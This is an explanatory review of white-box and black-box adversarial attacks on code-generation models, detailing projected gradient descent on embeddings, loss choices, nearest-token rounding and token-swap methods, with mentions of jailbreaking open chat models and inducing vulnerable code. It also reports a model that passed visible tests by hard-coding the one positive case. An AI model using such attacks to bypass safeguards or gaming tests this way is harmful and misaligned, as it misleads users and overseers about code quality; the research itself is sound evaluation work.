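# Evaluating adversarial attacks on code-generation models: genuine adversarial variants and output degradation

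## Code-generation models and adversarial prompts

A code-generation model is a language model that writes programs from a description in ordinary language, unfinished code, or both. An adversarial prompt is an input that someone has altered to make the model write a worse program. Researchers usually measure the damage by testing the programs the model writes from the original prompts and from the altered ones, then comparing how many pass. A lower pass rate establishes that the programs got worse, but not how they got worse.

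Take a small task, made up here in the usual format:

```python
def count_in_range(values, low, high):
    """
    Return how many numbers in values lie between low and high,
    counting both ends of the range.

    count_in_range([1, 4, 6, 9], 2, 7) => 2
    count_in_range([3, 8], 5, 6) => 0
    """
```

The top line is the signature, which sets the function's name and inputs. The text between the triple quotes is the docstring, which here contains a description and two examples. A competent model completes the function with something like `return sum(low <= v <= high for v in values)`.

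Suppose an attacker alters the prompt but leaves the request for the count clear, and the model writes `return sum(low < v < high for v in values)`. This program runs and gets both examples right, but it leaves out any number exactly on a boundary. It therefore fails a test with the values 2, 5 and 7 and the range 2 to 7, returning 1 instead of 3.

Suppose instead that the alteration garbles "how many", so that the prompt now reads as a request for the numbers themselves. The model writes `return [v for v in values if low <= v <= high]`, which is correct for that request but fails because the tests still check for a count. Or suppose the alteration makes the docstring unintelligible and the model outputs `return low) values values values (`, which Python cannot parse.

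Each of these outputs counts as one failed task, but the model received the original request and got it wrong only when it wrote the strict inequalities. The prompt that produced that program is an *adversarial variant*, an altered prompt that still asks for the same program but yields a coherent program that is wrong or insecure. The list of numbers is a *changed task*, a coherent program for a different request, which the model produced because the altered prompt no longer asks for the original one. The unparseable line is *generation collapse*, output that is no longer a serious attempt at any task.

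An evaluator cannot always tell from the program alone whether an attack changed the task in the prompt or the model solved the wrong task, so the evaluator has to read the prompt as well. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked an unattacked model for a program that finds the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits. The model's program returned the largest digit in the list, which is the answer to a more common problem with similar wording.

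Collapse needs no attacker either. The same researchers found that the smallest models they tried wrote syntactically invalid Python about a fifth of the time, and that one way of choosing the output, beam search, often repeated lines of code endlessly. (A single missing bracket in an otherwise sensible function would hardly count as collapse. A failed parse is evidence for it, usually good evidence.)

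### From prompt to program

A language model's tokenizer first splits a prompt into *tokens*, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a short word, part of a long one, a bracket, or a run of spaces. In *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening*, Tai (2026) attacked CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens. Tai also tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which has a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens.

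How text is split into tokens matters for code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, added tokens for runs of whitespace to a vocabulary designed for prose, which let them represent code with roughly 30% fewer tokens. The same text can also be split in several valid ways, and *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) suggests that different splits of the same prompt could steer a model towards different algorithms for the same task.

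The model then maps each token to a vector, its *token embedding*. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) writes this mapping as a function E from a token v in the vocabulary to an embedding E(v) in ℝᵏ, a list of k real numbers. In practice E is a lookup table with one row per token, so each position in a CodeLlama prompt can hold only one of 32,016 vectors.

The model's later layers process any vector they receive, whether or not it came from the embedding table. Someone who can insert vectors directly can therefore give the model an input that corresponds to no text.

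The model uses the embeddings to score every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token in the output. *Greedy decoding* appends the token with the highest score and repeats the calculation until the model produces an end marker or hits a length limit (512 new tokens in Tai's experiments). Austin and colleagues describe it as sampling at temperature 0, where temperature controls how likely lower-scoring tokens are to be chosen.

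Greedy decoding suits attack experiments because a given prompt produces the same program each time, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Any difference between the *clean* program, which the model writes from the unaltered prompt, and the *attacked* program, which it writes from the altered one, therefore comes from the prompt rather than from random sampling. A large difference may still have a small cause, because every token depends on those before it and one changed token near the start can affect the rest of the function.

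### HumanEval and MBPP

Most of the relevant experiments use one of two sets of tasks. HumanEval consists of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand, because their models had trained on much of GitHub's public code, which already contains solutions to many published problems. Each problem has a signature, a docstring and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which call the function on a known input and check the result. The model is given the signature and docstring but not the tests. In the most common protocol with greedy decoding, the model writes one program per task, and the program must pass every test to solve the task. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved. Chen and colleagues used tests rather than comparing programs with a reference solution because a correct program can take too many forms.

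Models seem to rely less than one might expect on the examples in a docstring, which are separate from the hidden tests. Tai replaced the expected outputs in HumanEval's docstrings with wrong values and left the rest of each prompt unchanged. CodeLlama still solved 32.9% of the tasks under one kind of corruption and 34.1% under another, compared with about 36% with the examples intact.

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is larger and plainer. Austin and colleagues collected 974 short tasks from crowd workers, typically a one-sentence description with three assert statements as tests. The original prompt shows the model the same asserts that judge its program, so MBPP has hidden tests only when the evaluator holds some back. Very occasionally, a model exploited the visible asserts. Asked to recognise Woodall numbers (a particular integer sequence), one wrote a function that accepts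 only 383, the one positive case among the asserts.

Tests miss some errors, whether or not they are hidden from the model. One MBPP task asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every solution from the best model deleted all occurrences, yet passed, because no test string contained the character more than twice. When Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 tasks, the number of tasks with a passing solution fell from 33 to 29.

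The same could happen to `count_in_range`. If no test puts a number on a boundary, the program with strict inequalities passes and the attack goes unrecorded, whereas the unparseable line fails under any test suite. A weak test suite therefore misses some adversarial variants but catches nearly all collapse, so collapse is overrepresented among the recorded failures.

### White-box and black-box access

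An attacker with *white-box* access has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each input number would change the model's output. An attacker with *black-box* access can only send prompts and read the answers.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) assumes a black-box attacker who queries a deployed service, for instance through a code editor plugin. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows equally little about the model but can change other people's prompts before they reach it, either from a compromised server or from inside the company.

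The attacks in both papers mostly look like text a person might type. Liu and colleagues alter characters, words and sentences. Tessa and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rewrite comments as a beginner's questions, remove comments, add code that never runs, and turn guidance such as "validate inputs" into its opposite. That last attack fits the definitions above poorly. If the prompt now includes an instruction to disable validation, a program without validation arguably meets the request, but Tessa and colleagues treat the task as unchanged throughout.

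Embedding attacks need white-box access because the attacker must have the model's weights to compute gradients and control its input layer to deliver a perturbed vector. Commercial services usually accept only text. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) adds that a perturbation found on one model does not transfer directly to another, because their embedding spaces differ.

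The same paper points out that anyone who downloads an open chat assistant can attack it in this way and extract content it would normally refuse to give. That threat is less relevant to faulty code. A user who attacks a private copy of CodeLlama gets bad programs and harms nobody else, and someone with enough control over another person's model to insert vectors could presumably just edit the programs it produces.

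An attacker can get around the delivery problem by replacing each perturbed vector with the closest real token embedding (*nearest-token projection*). This turns the input back into text, which can be sent to any service, but the attacker still needs the model's weights for the search.

Ten free tokens from CodeLlama's vocabulary allow about 10⁴⁵ sequences, too many to try one by one, so the attack searches among embeddings, where gradients give a direction to move in. Tai used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts a prompt's embeddings along the gradient within a size limit, together with nearest-token projection. Tai presents this attack as a stress test and states that it is not a model of natural-language edits.

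### What goes wrong when every failure counts alike

Tai's attack reduced the number of HumanEval tasks CodeLlama solved from 15 of 20 (75%) to 3 (15%). Tai concluded that the attack had caused generation collapse. If that is right, the result, which could be reported as an 80% attack success rate, is very weak evidence of how the model responds when a developer phrases a docstring oddly or an attacker adds a misleading comment.

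Tai's milder edits, such as synonyms, renamed variables and added comments, lowered CodeLlama's pass rate on all 164 tasks from 36% to 33% on average. An embedding attack lowered the model's pass rate by sixty points, but on a different set of tasks, so the comparison is rough. The three-point drop from plausible edits does not clearly show a fragility that users would notice.

Counting collapsed outputs as adversarial variants also makes defences look more effective than they are. Suppose an attack makes a model fail 60 tasks it used to solve, 50 through collapse and 10 through adversarial variants. A filter that only detects garbled prompts and restores the originals could recover the 50, and its designers could claim to have cut the attack's success by five sixths. The ten coherent but wrong programs would remain, and these are the worrying failures because a programmer will notice unparseable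 code as soon as anyone runs it but may never notice a boundary error.

Security scores can make a defence look better than it is. Many evaluations use static analysers, which scan a program for dangerous patterns without running it and so may find little wrong with a program whose core logic is missing. The analyser can then count the broken program as a success for the defence, even though a pass-rate measure would count it as a success for the attacker. Tessa and colleagues tested three methods meant to make models write secure code and found that 37% to 60% of the outputs rated secure did not work. Under attack, only 3% to 17% of programs were both secure and functional.

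Liu and colleagues define the attacker's aim broadly, listing functional errors, exploitable flaws, biased responses and denial of service together as ways of degrading a model's output. That breadth suits a threat model, which is meant to leave nothing out, but scoring attacks under this single category would hide the difference at issue.

Tai uses "variant" both for altered prompts, as in the nine "variants" that swap one verb for another, and for programs, as in the remark that PGD causes collapse "rather than preserving a high-information adversarial variant of the clean completion". The two uses need separate terms because a reworded prompt can ask for the same thing yet yield a program that looks nothing like the clean one, while a prompt that asks for something else can change the program by only one character. From here on, "adversarial variant" refers only to a prompt, and "attacked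 program" refers to whatever the model writes in response to an altered prompt.

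## How projected gradient descent perturbs a prompt's embeddings

When a developer trains a language model, they use the gradient of a loss to adjust the weights while the training text stays fixed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the input. It is a standard way to attack image classifiers, because pixel values can change by small amounts. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker using PGD on a language model applies it to the embeddings instead.

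Miljković, Gnjatović and colleagues (2026), in *An Embedding-Space Adversarial Attack against the Qwen Large Language Model*, give the algorithm in a plain form:

1. Look up the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Call them e, a table of numbers with one row per token.
2. Add a perturbation δ, a table of the same shape that starts at zero everywhere.
3. Run the model on e + δ and compute a loss L, a single number that is low when the model's predictions suit the attacker.
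4. Compute the gradient of L with respect to δ. For every coordinate, it gives the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply.
5. Move every coordinate of δ by a fixed amount η in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Clip δ: reset any coordinate above ε to ε, and any coordinate below −ε to −ε.
7. Go back to step 2 with the new δ, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Steps 2 to 6 fit in one line:

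δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ − η · sign(∇L(e + δₜ)), −ε, ε)

Here δₜ is the perturbation after t rounds, ∇L is the gradient with respect to δ, η is the step size, and ε is the perturbation limit. The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged.

With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, a gradient of −0.002 in each of the first three rounds moves a coordinate's δ to 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3, which the clip reduces to 0.25. If the coordinate's clean value is 0.03, its perturbed value can never exceed 0.28. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so a neighbouring coordinate with a gradient of 4 also moves by 0.1 in the first round, but in the opposite direction.

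Using only the sign of the gradient works well in practice. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, compared five update rules, including ordinary gradient descent and the Adam optimiser, and found that signed steps were the most stable. Their attack omits step 6 because they set no limit on the perturbation, so that they could study worst-case behaviour.

Miljković and colleagues set a limit, ε, on the perturbation to keep the perturbed embeddings close to the originals. This is an ℓ∞ limit, so it caps the change in each coordinate but not the number of coordinates that change. Signed steps normally change all of them, so a small ε does not guarantee a small change to the prompt as a whole.

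The "projection" in projected gradient descent is the clipping in step 6. Nearest-token projection is a separate operation that the steps above do not include.

### What the loss rewards

PGD lowers whatever loss the attacker supplies, so the choice of loss has a large effect on what kind of failure comes out.

An *untargeted* attack makes the clean program less likely. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token, summed over the program's tokens. The attacker wants the clean program's cross-entropy to be high, so L is that cross-entropy with its sign reversed. A *targeted* attack makes a program the attacker has chosen more likely, so L is the cross-entropy of that program.

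Invented numbers for `count_in_range` show how differently the two behave. Suppose the clean completion has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The cross-entropy is then 2.1. If a perturbation makes the model likely to generate strict inequalities instead, so that the two original comparison tokens fall to 0.01 each while the other 18 stay at 0.9, the cross-entropy rises to 11.1. If a perturbation damages the prompt so much that the model spreads its probability evenly over CodeLlama's 32,016 tokens, the cross-entropy rises to about 207.

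An untargeted attack moves towards the largest of these numbers, and collapse scores almost nineteen times as high as the boundary error. The program with strict inequalities already fails a test, but the loss doesn't depend on test results, so the gradient keeps pointing towards further damage. An attacker could run the tests after every round and stop at the first failure, which might catch a coherent wrong program before the output collapses. An attack with a fixed number of rounds will often continue past such a program.

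The untargeted loss also rewards changes that leave the program correct. If the model switches from the one-line sum to a loop with a counter, the attack counts as a success because the original tokens become unlikely, even though the new program passes every test.

Collapse is not inevitable. A model that confidently writes a well-formed program for some other task also assigns the clean program a low probability, and a model trained on a great deal of working code strongly tends to write working code. But the untargeted loss does nothing to preserve that tendency. Tai's section on the CodeLlama attack does not name the loss, so it is unclear how much the objective contributed to the collapse.

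With a targeted loss, the ranking reverses. Suppose the target is the program with strict inequalities. On the clean prompt, the model already finds 18 of the target's 20 tokens likely, so the attack only has to raise the probability of the other two. Garbling the prompt would make all 20 unlikely and raise the loss, so gradient descent moves away from garbled prompts. The coherence comes from the target, so if an attacker chose a nonsense target, the loss would fall as the model became more likely to output that nonsense.

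*Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (2025) presents HACKODE, an attack whose targeted loss is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and a chosen piece of vulnerable code. HACKODE then compares the lines of the model's response with the correct code to check that the intended flaw has appeared. Nonsensical output should fail this check.

A targeted attack requires the evaluator to choose a bug in advance, so a low success rate may mean that the model is robust, or only that this bug was hard to induce. The loss stops at the target's last token, so it does not constrain what the model writes after that.

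Untargeted losses are poorly suited to finding coherent errors in generated code, but they are common in work on classifiers. A classifier returns one of its labels however scrambled its input is, so any output other than the right answer is still an answer. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (2022) finds the embedding perturbation that most increases a code model's loss on the correct label, then trains the model to predict that label despite the perturbation. Earlier work on code had mostly used rewrites that preserve a program's meaning, which produce real programs but are hard to optimise. The paper calls its own off-vocabulary inputs "virtual" adversarial examples. A model that writes programs has no fixed list of labels, so an untargeted attack can push it into output that is not an answer at all.

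Adversarial training for chat models, which teaches them to withstand such attacks, tends to use targets instead. *MixAT* (2025) looks for the perturbation within the ε limit that makes a specified response most likely. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes a training set that gives each prompt a target response for the attack and a reference response for the model to learn. It presents PGD on embeddings as a substitute for a search over tokens, which would make each round of training much slower.

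### A wrong answer in a fluent sentence

Miljković and colleagues used a targeted loss against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open chat model:

L = Σₖ γᵏ · CE(ŷₙ₊ₖ, yₖ), summed from k = 1 to K

The target's tokens are y₁ to y_K, n is the length of the prompt, ŷₙ₊ₖ is the model's scores for the k-th token after the prompt, and CE is the cross-entropy for that token. The decay constant γ gives earlier tokens more weight. With γ = 0.8, for example, the first token would count 0.8 and the fifth about 0.33. The reasoning is that a model that gets the opening tokens right will tend to get the rest right, but a wrong opening makes everything after it wrong too. In the experiment, K covered the whole target.

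The prompt listed three results from a maths test (Marko 91, Milan 88, Dusan 62) and asked who scored highest. Without the attack, the model named Marko and gave his score. The attackers set "Milan got the best result." as the target, ran PGD on the embeddings, and got exactly that sentence back. They never rounded the vectors to tokens, so the text of the prompt stayed the same.

The model received vectors that correspond to no text and wrote a grammatical, relevant and false sentence, so input from outside the valid token set does not always lead to collapse.

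Little more can be concluded from this example. Miljković and colleagues selected it themselves and report no success rate and no values for ε, the step size or the number of rounds, so readers can't tell how large the perturbation was or how often the attack fails. The target was also very short and close to what the model would have written anyway. Once the model has produced "Milan", the words "got the best result" are an easy continuation, so the attack may have had to change little more than the first word. The researchers conclude that embedding manipulation can "override the model's reasoning", but forcing an opening word would give the same output and show little about reasoning. Making the model write an incorrect function of a hundred tokens, with its brackets closed and its variables defined, would be a much harder test.

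Schwinn and colleagues provide broader evidence. They measured the perplexity of responses with and without their embedding attack. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and garbled prose usually scores high. In every model they tested, the attacked responses had lower perplexity than the clean ones. This is evidence against collapse into random tokens, but weaker evidence against collapse into repetition, because a line repeated many times is very predictable and also scores low.

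Tai perturbed the prompt itself, whereas Schwinn and colleagues left the instruction's embeddings unchanged and optimised extra vectors placed after it, because they expected a direct attack on the instruction to overfit and degrade the text. A model is presumably more likely to write something sensible when its instruction is intact, so the fluency they observed may not carry over to Tai's attack. Schwinn and colleagues also found that perturbations from the last round of optimisation succeeded less often than some from earlier rounds, which is another reason not to assume that longer attacks work better.

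### Getting back to text

The methods for turning a perturbed prompt back into text differ mainly in when they do it.

Running PGD to the end and then applying nearest-token projection once can fail in two opposite ways, both because the attacker sends a different input from the one whose loss PGD lowered. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), the perturbations were so small that projection returned the original prompt exactly, which removed the attack. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), projection moved the optimised embedding further than the attack could tolerate, and the effect disappeared.

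Rounding to tokens in every iteration avoids that mismatch. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, explain that a method called PEZ always converts its continuous vectors to tokens before it runs the model, so every loss it computes is the loss of a real prompt. However, a gradient describes how the loss changes near the current point, and the next token may be far away. The rounded prompt can stay the same for many iterations and then change to include a token whose effect the gradient did not predict. Frequent rounding does not guarantee success either. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* also tried token-level projection during optimisation, but its attack still failed.

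Tai describes "30 PGD steps with nearest-token projection", which could mean projecting after every step or only once at the end. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which, because projecting only at the end means testing a prompt that the optimiser never evaluated.

#### Mixing tokens

Geisler and colleagues represent each position as a list of weights, one for every token in the vocabulary, instead of treating its embedding as a free vector. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. An ordinary token has one weight of 1 and the rest 0. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. For example, a position might hold 60% "count", 30% "list" and 10% "sum", and the attack can shift those percentages smoothly.

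Each round begins with a gradient step on the weights, which usually makes some of them negative or changes their total. A first projection then moves the weights to the nearest list with no negative values and the required total, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

No tokenizer can produce a token that is 60% one word and 30% another, so a second projection limits the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Geisler and colleagues use an easily computed version, 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. It is 0 for a single token, 0.54 for the 60–30–10 mixture and 0.9 for an even split among ten tokens. When the mixture at a position is too even, the projection pushes it towards fewer candidates.

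The algorithm then picks the token with the largest weight at every position and runs the model on the resulting text. It keeps the best text found so far and returns it at the end. The returned prompt has therefore always been tested on the model, which would not be the case if the algorithm rounded only once, at the end.

On one example prompt, the two projections cut the number of candidates per position from about 65,000 to about 10. The entropy limit seems to have little effect. In a test on the chat model Vicuna, adding it lowered the average cross-entropy of the target from 0.085 to 0.078, a difference that could be noise given standard errors of about 0.01. Geisler and colleagues credit most of their improvement over an earlier mixing method to the way they represent the mixture. They also concede that good text prompts remain much harder to find than good mixtures, and that the search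 can go many rounds without improving.

In *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of mixture with a different update rule. They multiply each weight by a positive factor that depends on its gradient, then rescale the weights. Positive weights therefore stay positive, and the weights never leave the permitted range.

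Even a list of genuine tokens may change when it is converted to text and tokenized again. For example, the attack might choose two tokens that together spell a common word, which the tokenizer will encode as a single token. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which adopts the projections of Geisler and colleagues, therefore converts each candidate to text and back to tokens before using it. An evaluation that skips this check may report results for token sequences that no typed prompt could produce.

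The same paper also changes the objective by basing the loss on responses sampled from the model, whereas the methods above score one fixed target. For code, such an objective could in principle reward only programs that parse, run and fail a test. Unlike the untargeted loss, it would then not reward garbage output, and it would not limit the evaluator to one bug.

#### Swapping whole tokens

The oldest of these ideas never leaves the vocabulary. HotFlip, a 2017 attack on text classifiers that Miljković and colleagues cite as background, uses the gradient to choose substitutions in the text. In terms of token embeddings, if g is the gradient of the loss at some position, the estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is

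(E(b) − E(a)) · g

where E(a) and E(b) are the two embeddings. One gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every possible replacement at every position.

The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings. This assumption is poor when the embeddings are far apart, so later attacks use the scores only to shortlist replacement tokens. In each round, for example, HACKODE generates a batch of new sequences, each with one token replaced with one chosen at random from the shortlist.

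Swapping tokens avoids rounding entirely, but it can still produce garbled prompts. HACKODE starts from random symbols, and its scoring formula doesn't favour readable text. The mixing methods have the same weakness. Geisler and colleagues mention that an attacker can add a loss term that rewards low perplexity in the prompt, but a fluent prompt can still describe the wrong program.

### Gradient attacks on code

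Very little of this work studies code-generation models. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026), a black-box study, names only one white-box test of robustness in code generation. In that 2023 experiment, Zhu and Zhang attacked GPT-2 as it wrote Python, using a loss computed from the model's scores for each output token. The paper leaves out Tai and HACKODE, but such tests are still few when those are included.

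Most defences for code models also start from text. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) retrains models on perturbed data. It assumes a black-box attacker who aims for "incorrect, insecure, or syntactically flawed code" without distinguishing between the three.

Some seemingly relevant papers concern a different kind of embedding. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) attacks embedding models for code, which turn a whole snippet into one vector so that a search engine can match it to a query. The attack edits the snippet until its vector is closer to the query's, which damages the search ranking. It does not perturb a model's token embeddings.

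*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) tests whether language models that scan C and C++ code for flaws can be misled by edits that should not change what the code does. To keep the code valid, Sun and colleagues use gradients to choose token swaps only in places where the compiler accepts almost any text: variable names, comments, inactive preprocessor sections and branches that never run. They checked syntax with the parser Tree-sitter on 5,000 functions and compiled a subset of 1,434 with gcc. Renaming variables was the riskiest edit, but about 91% of the renamed functions in the subset still compiled. They do not claim to prove that the edited programs behave identically to the originals.

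Their scoring rule is worth copying. An attack succeeds only if the model returns a well-formed answer with the wrong verdict, and a refusal or an unparseable answer counts as a failure. Over 99.9% of answers were well formed, so breakdowns in the output can explain almost none of the successes. Under a comparable rule for code generation, an unparseable program would not count as a success.

The compiler check transfers less well to code generation. Comments should not matter to a program that scans code for flaws, so filling them with odd tokens leaves its task unchanged. In a HumanEval prompt, however, the docstring describes the function the model must write. Python accepts any words between the triple quotes, so a prompt can pass every syntax check even after an attack has replaced "how many" with gibberish.

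## Why perturbed prompts leave the set of valid tokens

CodeLlama's embedding table contains 32,016 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, which make up its *valid token set*. With 16 bits per number, at least 10^19,000 different vectors could fill one position in a prompt, so almost none of them belong to a token.

A signed gradient step shifts all 4,096 coordinates by the same amount, η. It would land on another token only if that token's embedding differed from the current one by exactly η, in the right direction, in every coordinate. Training does not space embeddings this way, so PGD almost certainly leaves the set of valid tokens at its first step. *MixAT* likewise notes that perturbed embeddings do not generally correspond to tokens.

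A shift of 0.0001 in one coordinate is enough to move a token's embedding out of the valid set, so leaving the set doesn't show that an attack is strong. How far the vector moves matters more, as does which token it becomes if the attacker turns it back into text.

### How far ε lets a vector move

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* defines the permitted perturbations as all those with ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε at every position i in the prompt. The subscript p sets how to measure size. With p = 2 it is ordinary length, and p = ∞ gives the per-coordinate limit that Tai used, with ε = 0.5. An attack that uses the whole ℓ∞ allowance changes each of d coordinates by ε, so by Pythagoras the perturbation of one token has length

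√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d

For ε = 0.5 and d = 4,096, a perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to 0.5 × √4,096 = 32 under p = ∞, but only 0.5 under p = 2. Readers therefore can't compare the limits in two papers without knowing which norm each one uses.

Whether a change of 32 is large depends on the length of the embeddings. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* reports a standard deviation of about 0.02 for the entries in the embedding table of R1-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If the entries average about zero, a typical embedding with 4,096 coordinates has a length of about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) measured embedding lengths in Qwen2-7B-Instruct and found a maximum of 1.03. Neither figure is for CodeLlama, but its embeddings would have to be about 25 times as long as R1-Llama's for a change of 32 to equal their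 length.

At that limit, every coordinate of the perturbed vector is close to +0.5 or −0.5, and the original token contributes only about 0.02 to each. Llama models rescale each vector to a standard size before the first attention layer. This removes the excess length, but the original token still contributes only about 4% as much as the perturbation.

The limit also looks loose compared with the gaps between tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbour, defining distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The median distance was 0.106, and 90% of tokens had a neighbour within about 0.134.

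BERT-tiny is a poor stand-in for CodeLlama, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure for a large model. Suppose that every coordinate of every token's embedding is an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. Real embeddings have more structure, so the results are only good for orders of magnitude. Two tokens chosen at random would then differ by about 0.1 in their most different coordinate. A limit of 0.5 around any token would enclose practically the whole vocabulary, so clipping would put almost no restriction on which tokens PGD can reach.

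Other researchers have used much smaller values of ε. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* sets it at 0.001 to 0.002, far too small to change one token into another in BERT-tiny, even for the closest pair. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) tried values from 0.005 to 0.05 on Llama-3-8B and found that the attack's success rate usually peaked somewhere in the middle of that range. It describes ε as a "perturbation percentage", so its units may differ from Tai's.

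ε is only an upper limit, so the actual change may have been smaller. Tai reports 30 steps but no step size. If the projection to tokens came only at the end, a step size of 0.001 would have moved no coordinate by more than 0.03, while a step size above about 0.017 could have moved one to the limit. Measuring how far the vectors moved would show whether they reached it.

### Rounding to the nearest token

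A two-dimensional example shows what nearest-token projection does. A model has three tokens, "sort" at (0.02, 0.01), "order" at (0.03, 0.01) and "ring" at (−0.02, 0.03). An attack moves "sort" to (0.02 − ε, 0.01 + ε).

| ε | Perturbed vector | Distance to "sort" | Distance to "order" | Distance to "ring" | Rounds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | (0.016, 0.014) | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.039 | sort |
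| 0.03 | (−0.010, 0.040) | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.014 | ring |
| 0.5 | (−0.480, 0.510) | 0.707 | 0.714 | 0.665 | ring |

At 0.004, a model that received the vector directly might behave differently, but rounding restores "sort" and undoes the attack. Rounding switches to "ring" at about 0.017, where the vector is equally far from "sort" and "ring". "Order" is the closest token to "sort" and the only one that would have preserved the request, but the attack moved the vector the other way.

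At 0.5, the vector is far from all three tokens. Its distance to "ring" is about fifteen times the distance between "sort" and "ring", yet the rule returns "ring" because some token is always nearest. Someone who sees only the rounded prompt can't tell whether the vector was 0.014 or 0.665 away from the nearest token.

The squared distance from a vector x to a token t is |x|² − 2x·t + |t|². The first term is the same for every token, so the nearest token is the one with the largest value of

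2x·t − |t|²

When x is very long, the first term dominates, and the chosen token is roughly the one whose embedding extends furthest in the direction of x, whether or not it is a synonym.

In thousands of dimensions, how close a perturbation gets to another token depends heavily on its direction. Under the random model above, an attack that moves every coordinate of one token towards another passes the halfway point at ε ≈ 0.018. With random signs, even ε = 0.05 would almost never be enough, because the small moves mostly cancel out.

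At ε = 0.5, a perturbation with random signs would leave more than a thousand of CodeLlama's 32,016 tokens closer to the perturbed vector than the original token is, so an attack that uses no gradient could replace every word in a docstring. Random perturbations of the same size would therefore be a useful control for PGD, and testing them takes little compute. If they lower the pass rate as much as PGD does, the gradient has contributed little.

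### What survives the rounding

The attack in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* places one optimised vector before a maths problem to keep the model reasoning indefinitely. In one of several experiments to find out why rounding cancels the effect, the researchers trained two such vectors separately and tested points on the straight line between them. Without rounding, the loss was low at both ends and fairly stable nearby, but with rounding it was high along the whole line, including the ends.

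They also added random noise during training, hoping to find a vector that would still work when replaced by a real token. The attack converged even with noise of standard deviation 0.2, ten times the spread of the embeddings, but rounding the vector to the nearest token cancelled its effect. Using other measures of distance, such as cosine similarity, did not help. Random noise probably does less harm than rounding because it spreads over thousands of directions and leaves the useful one mostly intact, whereas a real token may have almost no component in that direction.

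An attacker who wants usable text can try to keep the vectors near the tokens from the start. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) penalises the squared distance between each vector and the average token embedding, because the 32,000 embeddings of Llama2-7B-chat cluster around that average. The token mixtures that Geisler and colleagues use have a similar effect without a penalty, since a weighted average of embeddings can't be longer than the longest of them. Neither method guarantees that a vector is close to a token. In the random model, every token is about 1.28 from the centre and 1.81 from every other token, so a vector at the centre has no token nearby.

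Rounding is also an unreliable way to interpret a vector. A *continuous prompt* is a series of vectors trained to make a model do a task, and the vectors need not match any text. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) argues that for any text, even one unrelated to the task, there is a continuous prompt that rounds to that text and still makes the model do the task well.

An evaluator therefore needs to know what the model received. If the attack fed in perturbed vectors directly, as Miljković and colleagues did, the nearest tokens may spell out the original question while the vectors have a very different effect. If the attack first rounded the vectors to tokens, the model received the rounded text, and a person can read it to see what was requested.

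### Vectors outside the vocabulary can still be useful

Miljković and colleagues got a fluent answer from vectors that match no text. Training on such vectors can even improve a model. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added random noise to the embeddings while fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B to follow instructions. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an older model 64.7% of the time, up from 29.8% without the noise. Scores on factual questions stayed about the same.

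Their noise was small, though. They drew each coordinate from the range −1 to 1 and multiplied it by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens, d is the number of embedding dimensions and α sets the strength. With α = 5, 100 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, no coordinate moves by more than 0.008, about a sixtieth of Tai's limit. Their model was also trained on the noisy inputs, whereas CodeLlama had not been trained on inputs perturbed by PGD.

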